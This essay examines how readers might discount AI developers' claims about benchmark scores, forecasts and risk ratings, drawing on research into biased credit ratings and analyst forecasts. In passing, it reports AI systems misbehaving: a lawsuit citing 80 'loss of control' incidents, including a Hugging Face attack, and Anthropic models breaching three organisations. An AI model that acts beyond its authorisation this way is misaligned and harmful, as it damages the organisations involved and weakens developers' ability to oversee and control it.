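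These results were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which gave Moody's and Standard & Poor's more valuable reputations to protect. The researchers argue that the agencies were protecting themselves from blame. An economic recovery would also produce more false warnings, because few companies default in one, but the researchers report that the business cycle did not drive their results.

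The study covers ordinary corporate bonds, whose ratings had held up fairly well in the crisis. It doesn't show how liability affected ratings of mortgage securities, which had been much more inflated. For structured securities like these, Congress asked the SEC to set up a system that would assign a rating agency to each new one, so that the issuer could no longer choose, but Bush notes that the SEC never put the system into operation.

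A simple calculation explains why liability can produce false warnings. Suppose that a false warning costs the rater c, a missed default costs it L, and the chance of default is p. Warning costs the rater (1−p)c on average and staying silent costs it pL, so it should warn whenever

p > c/(c+L)

If a missed default costs nine times as much as a false warning, the rater should warn when the chance of default is above 10%. If a new law raises that to 49 times as much, the rater should warn when the chance is above 2%. If 20 of 1,000 bonds will default, the rater might warn about 100 bonds before the law, including 15 of the 20, and about 400 after it, including 19. It would miss fewer defaults, but the share of its warnings that were correct would fall from 15% to under 5%.

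### The cases against AI developers

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, Attorney General Rob Bonta said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and accused OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The case has only just begun, and OpenAI can still contest these allegations.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, has opened a broader inquiry. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*). Axios reported that the inquiry was about AI safety and had already been under way for weeks (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*). At the time of these reports it was still an investigation, which could end without charges.

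If courts punish developers mainly for missing dangers, developers will probably issue more warnings. They may say of every new model that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability, as OpenAI said of GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills. That statement was informative partly because OpenAI had not said it about earlier models. If every system card contained it, readers could not tell which models were close to the threshold. Anthropic's prospectus shows how fear of lawsuits can encourage a company to list dangers without saying how likely they are.

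Less informative warnings could still make people safer if they triggered safeguards. A false warning about a bond makes borrowing more expensive for a sound company, and a false warning about a model might stop some biologists from using it for legitimate work. But a missed danger in a model could kill a great many people. When the harm from missing a danger is that much larger than the harm from a false warning, a developer should apply safeguards even if the danger is unlikely. It could keep the warning informative by publishing its estimate of the probability and the evidence for it, along with its decision.

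A greater risk is that developers will look less carefully. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents, and prosecutors could use its records against it. If 80 known incidents lead to a lawsuit, managers at other developers may hesitate to count theirs. Courts and legislators could counter this by imposing smaller penalties on developers that find and promptly report their own failures, and larger ones on those that hide failures or never look.

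What a developer is liable for also matters. Piorkowski recounts that the investigation that led to the Global Settlement began with Merrill Lynch analysts whose internal comments about companies contradicted their published advice. Since 2003, an SEC rule has required analysts to certify that their reports reflect their personal views. Honest analysts have little to fear from that rule even when a forecast is badly wrong, so the rule gives them no reason to fill their reports with defensive warnings.

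The people who write an AI developer's risk reports could sign a similar statement, and add that they have left out no test result that would change the conclusion. The developer would then face punishment for hiding evidence or for publishing a judgement its own assessors didn't believe. The rule would not catch assessors who sincerely underestimate the danger. It would also be hard to enforce, because proving what someone believed usually takes internal messages, and people write those more carefully once lawyers start reading them.

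## How much should a reader discount a developer's claim?

None of these reforms removed bias completely, and some took years to work, so investors still had to decide how much to discount an analyst's enthusiasm. Readers of a system card or a risk report face the same decision about the developer's claims, usually with less evidence. Records of investors' trades show how well people discount biased claims, and research on forecasting offers ways to calculate the discount.

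### How investors read biased advice

In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) compared how small and large investors traded on the New York Stock Exchange after analysts issued recommendations. They treated trades below $20,000 as coming from individuals and trades above $50,000 as coming from institutions. Trade size is an imperfect guide to who is trading, but they chose these limits using an earlier sample that recorded traders' identities.

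Analysts used five grades, from strong sell to strong buy, and fewer than 5% of their recommendations fell in the two lowest. Large investors bought after a "strong buy", did nothing unusual after a "buy" and sold after a "hold". In effect, they lowered each of these recommendations by one grade. When the analyst was affiliated, large investors didn't buy even after a "strong buy". Small investors took the grades literally and made no allowance for affiliation.

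Small investors may not have known which analysts were affiliated, but that doesn't explain why they failed to sell after a "hold" even though hardly any analyst ever said "sell". They also showed no unusual reaction to analysts whose firms never underwrote securities, though those firms were easy to identify and their recommendations were the least inflated.

An investor who followed affiliated analysts literally would have lagged the market by 17.8% over the next year, compared with 4.5% for one who followed unaffiliated analysts. Part of this gap arose because the two groups covered different companies. Among companies that had recently sold shares, following affiliated analysts returned 11.5% and following unaffiliated analysts returned 13.8%, while a benchmark of all such companies returned 15.8%.

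Buying only after a "strong buy" and selling after anything else reduced the shortfall to 3.9% for affiliated analysts and 2.5% for unaffiliated ones. This crude correction avoided most of the loss from taking the advice literally, but it didn't make the advice profitable.

Large investors could learn roughly how far to lower analysts' grades by comparing thousands of recommendations with the share prices that followed. Nobody has a comparable record for AI developers' risk ratings, so a reader who treats every rating of "very low" as "low" has no similar basis for choosing that discount.

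### Can statistics correct a biased forecast?

*A New Approach to Predicting Analyst Forecast Errors* (So, 2012) tested a more precise correction on 51,591 yearly earnings figures from 1980 to 2009. It made a second forecast for each company from the company's latest public figures, such as earnings, dividends and share price, based on how such figures had related to the following year's earnings in the past.

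Analysts' forecasts were too high by about 22 cents a share on average, while the statistical forecasts had no clear bias. When the statistical forecast was lower than the analysts', actual earnings tended to fall short of the analysts' forecast, and analysts usually lowered their forecasts before the results came out.

Yet the analysts were better at telling which companies would earn more. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.78 with actual earnings, compared with 0.73 for the statistical forecasts. The best prediction used both and gave the analysts more weight, so an investor who ignored them because they were biased would have lost useful information.

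So's method suggests that readers should make their own forecast before looking at the developer's. An outsider might extend the trend in independent test scores to next year and compare the result with the developer's forecast. A large gap doesn't prove the developer wrong, since its staff may have used a model that outsiders haven't seen, but it shows where to ask for evidence.

The right correction also depends on how far ahead the forecast is. Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, found that analysts' earnings forecasts were too high by 3 cents a share one quarter ahead and by 38 cents two years ahead. As a share of actual earnings, the error grew from about 10% to 28%. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) reports that in more recent data, forecasts are still too high on average and the bias still shrinks as the results approach.

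Van Binsbergen and his colleagues corrected the forecasts with a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of 2,000 decision trees. The method nearly eliminated the average bias at two years, but it reduced the average squared error by only about 6%, from 2.009 to 1.897, because most of the error was scatter, which correcting for bias cannot remove.

Even that improvement is disputed. Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, attribute the trading profits in the 2023 paper to look-ahead bias, meaning the method used information that wasn't available at the time. The profits vanished when they removed the bias, and simpler statistical methods forecast earnings just as accurately. Their criticism doesn't affect the measurements of analysts' errors, which come from comparing forecasts with results. But anyone who chooses a discount after seeing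 how a developer's forecasts turned out can introduce the same bias.

*Analyst Forecast Consistency* (Hilary and Hsu, 2013) found that analysts with more consistent errors had more influence on share prices, and that consistency mattered more than stated accuracy. Investors apparently prefer a steady bias, which they can subtract, over smaller errors they can't predict.

### Correct a forecast by its record

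Analysts publish enough forecasts for investors to learn how they usually err, but a reader may have only four from an AI developer. If the predicted events happened six months late on average, adding six months to the next forecast would put too much trust in four results, and ignoring them would waste evidence. The following procedure is a compromise. The numbers in these examples are illustrative unless they refer to a named company.

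1. List every dated forecast the developer made in a fixed period, and work out how late each event was.
2. Find the average delay for similar forecasts by comparable developers.
3. Give the developer's own average a weight of n/(n+k), where n is the number of forecasts, and give the group's average the remaining weight.
4. Add the result to the date in the new forecast.

If the group's forecasts were two months late on average and k is 6, the developer's own record gets a weight of 4/10, and the correction is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6 months. If the developer had made 24 forecasts with the same average delay, its own record would get a weight of 24/30, and the correction would be 5.2 months. For a new developer with no record, the correction would be two months, the group's average.

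The value of k is the number of forecasts at which the developer's record and the group's count equally. It should be high when individual forecasts are erratic and low when developers differ greatly from each other. It can be estimated as the variance of one developer's errors around its own average, divided by the variance of true average delays across developers. If the standard deviations are five months and two months respectively, k is 25/4, or about 6.

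With those figures, the corrected date would still typically be off by about five months in either direction. The correction shifts the middle of the range but barely narrows it. A reader who needs to be ready before the event should plan for the early end of the range.

The list in the first step must include forecasts that haven't yet come true. If four forecasts came true an average of six months late and a fifth is already 12 months overdue, the average delay is at least 7.2 months. The forecasts should also cover similar lengths of time, since a six-month delay is proportionally longer for a forecast about next spring than for one about 2035.

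When errors tend to repeat, a reader can use the simpler method in *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026). It averages several forecasts and adds a fraction of that average's last error. This worked about as well as estimating the best correction from past data. If the last event came eight months after the average predicted date, for example, a reader might add four months to the next average. The method adjusts quickly when forecasters change their habits, but a single unusual result can distort the correction. It suits economic figures that come out every quarter better than predictions about AI that may take years to resolve.

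A reader can make any of these corrections without judging the developer's honesty. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (2023) argues that some error patterns that look like psychological bias can arise when a forecaster sensibly gives less weight to noisy data. A developer that always finishes four months later than it forecast may be boasting, or may plan without allowing for delays. Either way, the reader should add four months to its forecasts.

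### Ask how likely the statement was if false

Claims about catastrophic risk rarely come with a record of past errors. A reader can still ask how often a developer would make the same statement if it were true and if it were false. If the developer would nearly always make it in either case, the statement conveys almost no information, however confident it sounds.

Suppose a reader thinks that 100 of every 1,000 new models are high-risk, and that developers describe 95% of the low-risk models and 60% of the high-risk ones as low-risk. Developers would then give this assurance for 855 low-risk models and 60 high-risk ones, so a model that receives it has a 60 in 915 chance of being high-risk. The assurance lowers the reader's estimate only from 10% to 6.6%.

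Now suppose developers report a high risk for the remaining models, which are 5% of the low-risk models (45) and 40% of the high-risk ones (40). Such an admission raises the estimated chance that a model is high-risk from 10% to 47%. It is much stronger evidence than an assurance because developers would rarely make it about a low-risk model.

An admission is weaker evidence if it also helps sell the product. Suppose buyers take a warning as a sign that a model is powerful, so developers issue warnings for 30% of low-risk models and 50% of high-risk ones.

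| What the developer says | Low-risk models (of 900) | High-risk models (of 100) | Chance that the risk is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk is low", when warnings lose sales | 855 | 60 | 6.6% |
| "Risk is high", when warnings lose sales | 45 | 40 | 47% |
| "Risk is low", when warnings attract sales | 630 | 50 | 7.4% |
| "Risk is high", when warnings attract sales | 270 | 50 | 16% |

Fashionable warnings also make reassurance slightly less informative, as the third row shows. If developers issued warnings equally often for safe and dangerous models, neither a warning nor a reassurance would change the reader's estimate of 10%. Malmendier and Shanthikumar start from a similar result in economic theory, by Crawford and Sobel. If a speaker wants listeners to do the same thing whatever the truth is, and can say anything without penalty, sensible listeners learn nothing from the speaker.

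In practice, a reader won't know these percentages, but needs only the ratio between them. In the second row of the table, developers are eight times as likely to admit a high risk when it is real as when it isn't (40% against 5%). That turns odds of 1 to 9 (10%) into odds of 8 to 9 (47%). A reader who thinks the ratio could be as low as 3 would get odds of 3 to 9 (25%). That range is wide, but both figures are well above 10%.

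The calculation also shows that distrust has a limit. A developer's reassurance may be worthless if the developer has a strong motive to give it, but it would be evidence of danger only if developers said "risk is low" more often about dangerous models than about safe ones.

Repeating a statement adds little evidence. Five independent assurances of the kind in the first row would reduce the estimate from 10% to about 1%, but if the same team reaches the same verdict five times by the same reasoning, the estimate should stay near 6.6%.

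### Read changes more than levels

A source with a constant bias can still report changes accurately. If a developer's method adds 15 points to every score, a model that should score 40% gets 55%, and its successor, which should score 50%, gets 65%. The reported ten-point improvement is still correct.

Large investors seem to have read recommendations this way. In Malmendier and Shanthikumar's data, large investors bought when an unaffiliated analyst raised a company to "buy" and sold when one lowered it to "buy". Small investors distinguished much less between the two changes. The paper also cites Jegadeesh and colleagues, who found that the change in a recommendation was informative even though its level was unreliable.

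But a source can also choose when to announce a change. Over one year, a portfolio that followed affiliated analysts' upgrades trailed one that followed their downgrades by more than 8.5 percentage points. Large investors reacted less favourably to affiliated analysts' upgrades than to other analysts'. An upgrade that might please a client deserves the same suspicion as a high rating, while a downgrade is closer to a claim against the analyst's own interest.

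The meaning of the rating scale can also change. Analysts with ties to a company's share offerings issued only 154 "sell" or "strong sell" recommendations in about nine years, and 69 of them came in 2002. Morgan Stanley's analysts issued 22 of those 69 while the bank was trying to repair its analysts' reputation during an SEC investigation. An investor who saw one of these downgrades could easily have mistaken a new policy at the bank for bad news about the company.

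Before trusting a change in an AI developer's figures, a reader should therefore check that four things stayed the same:

- the test questions and the rules for scoring them
- the harness, number of attempts and computing budget
- the definition of terms such as "leads", "research task" or "low risk"
- the models and uses that the figure covers

If the testing method has changed between models, the developer should apply the new method to the old model as well. Otherwise, the reader can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the model.

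The difference between two scores is also noisier than either score alone. If chance moves each score by about three points, it moves the difference by about four. Readers can learn very little from a two-point gain, even if the developer's bias never changes.

### A test score

OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of the three procedures, because ARC Prize published its own results the same day. Suppose a reader could check only one earlier OpenAI score against an outside result. OpenAI reported 88% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, seven points above the 81% on a public leaderboard. If developers' scores are two points too high on average (an illustrative figure) and k is 6, the correction is (1/7) × 7 + (6/7) × 2, or 2.7 points. The reader would expect about 97%.

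ARC Prize got 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features and 62.7% without them. The discount was too large for the first result and far too small for the second, because a percentage discount can't correct for a change of harness.

The second procedure works better here. OpenAI was very unlikely to publish a false score that ARC Prize could expose within hours, so the figure was credible as a measure of how Astra performed when used in one particular way. But OpenAI would have wanted to publish it whether or not Astra did well in the Standard harness. A reader who thought Astra had a 50% chance of scoring above 90% in that harness should have kept the same estimate after seeing the announcement.

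The third procedure reveals the mismatched comparison with the previous model. In the Standard harness, the gain was 55 points, not 92. A reader who dismissed the whole claim as hype would have missed a gain that was still very large.

### A forecast

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Two of its earlier claims were due in 2026: Altman's forecast of systems with novel insights and the goal of building an AI research intern. Both came true on time if we accept OpenAI's word on the intern. Amodei's forecast about code came true about ten months late at his own company, and Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any person was at least 11 months overdue in December 2026.

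OpenAI's average delay is therefore zero, and the other two forecasts average about 10.5 months. With k at 6, the correction is (2/8) × 0 + (6/8) × 10.5, or about eight months, which moves the date from March 2028 to November 2028. If a stricter judge decided that the research intern hadn't arrived by December 2026, OpenAI's average delay would be at least a month and a half, but the result would hardly change.

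This estimate is rough because the comparison group contains only two unusually bold forecasts. Amodei's forecast covered only six months, while OpenAI set its target more than two years in advance. OpenAI was also stating an aim rather than making a forecast, and companies often set aims they expect to miss.

An ambitious target attracts investors and recruits whether or not OpenAI is on course to meet it, so the announcement is limited evidence that it will. Suppose a reader had put the chance of success by March 2028 at 30%, and thinks OpenAI would announce the target 90% of the time if it were on course and 70% of the time if it weren't. The announcement should raise the reader's estimate to only 36%.

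Reducing the 36% because OpenAI has a motive to exaggerate would count that motive twice, since the 70% already reflects it.

Readers would learn more from a change in the target than from the target itself. If OpenAI moved the date to 2029, it would be admitting something investors might dislike. If it declared success early, readers would first have to check that it hadn't changed its definition of success.

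### A risk rating

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The first procedure can't correct either rating because it requires an average error, and without past catastrophes no one can calculate one for Anthropic or the wider group.

A developer would usually say "very low" whether or not it was true, so the earlier rating should have lowered a reader's concern only slightly. The increase in the rating deserves more attention. Suppose a reader saw a 20% chance that the risk had risen substantially since the last report. If Anthropic would raise its rating 40% of the time after such a rise and 10% of the time without one, the increase brings that chance to 50%.

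But Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had breached three organisations, and leaving the rating unchanged would have looked odd. If that pressure would have led it to raise the rating 20% of the time even without a substantial rise in risk, the chance that risk rose substantially goes up only to 33%. A developer loses less by admitting what outsiders already expect, so readers learn less from the admission.

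The ratings also changed in scope, from Claude Opus 5 alone to Anthropic's models together. Several models can pose more risk than one, even if no individual model is riskier than before. Anthropic's direct comparisons, such as the one between Sonnet 5 and earlier Sonnet models, avoid this problem. A reader can be fairly confident that Anthropic's own estimate of the risk rose during 2026, but not that "low" is the right rating.

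### When the discount goes too far

All three procedures can leave a claim almost unchanged or even strengthen it. A reader who halves every claim a developer makes will often do worse than one who believes them, especially when outsiders err in the opposite direction.

Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will score 90% on a hard test, the median outside expert predicts 50%, and the model scores 80%. A reader who trusted the developer would be off by ten points, and one who used the expert's forecast instead would be off by 30. Averaging the two forecasts gives 70%, which is also off by ten. To do better, the reader would need to know from earlier tests that developers tend to predict ten points too high and experts 30 points too low, and correct for both.

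The Forecasting Research Institute found that its median expert was underestimating progress, which suggests that this danger is realistic. Sceptics' claims need the same treatment as developers' claims. If a critic has made six dated predictions that AI would fail at something, a reader can list them, check how they turned out and adjust the critic's average toward the average for similar critics.

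Discounting a claim that is already too low makes its error larger. Hilary and Hsu found that some analysts deliberately forecast too low because this made their errors more consistent. If such an analyst predicts $0.97 for a company that will earn $1.00, a reader who takes off 5% gets $0.92, and the error grows from three cents to eight. METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much research was speeding up, so a reader who lowered the company's figure to correct for boasting would have moved further from METR's estimate.

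A blanket discount also gives developers no reason to improve. Suppose a developer's 12 past forecasts all came true on time, while the group's forecasts run two months late on average. The first procedure adds only (6/18) × 2, or about 0.7 months, to the developer's next forecast, while a blanket discount adds the full two months despite its record. Similarly, if readers dismiss every safety claim equally, a developer that ran 3,000 well-designed trials gains no more trust than one that ran 30.

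Too much scepticism can also do harm when preparation takes time. Suppose a developer says that a dangerous ability will arrive in 12 months, its record suggests adding six, and a government needs 15 months to prepare. Officials who dismiss the forecast as marketing and expect the ability in three years would wait until month 21 to start. If the corrected forecast of 18 months is right, they would be unprotected for 18 months. Officials who used the corrected forecast could wait until month 3, but because such forecasts are typically off by five months either way, they would do better to start at once.
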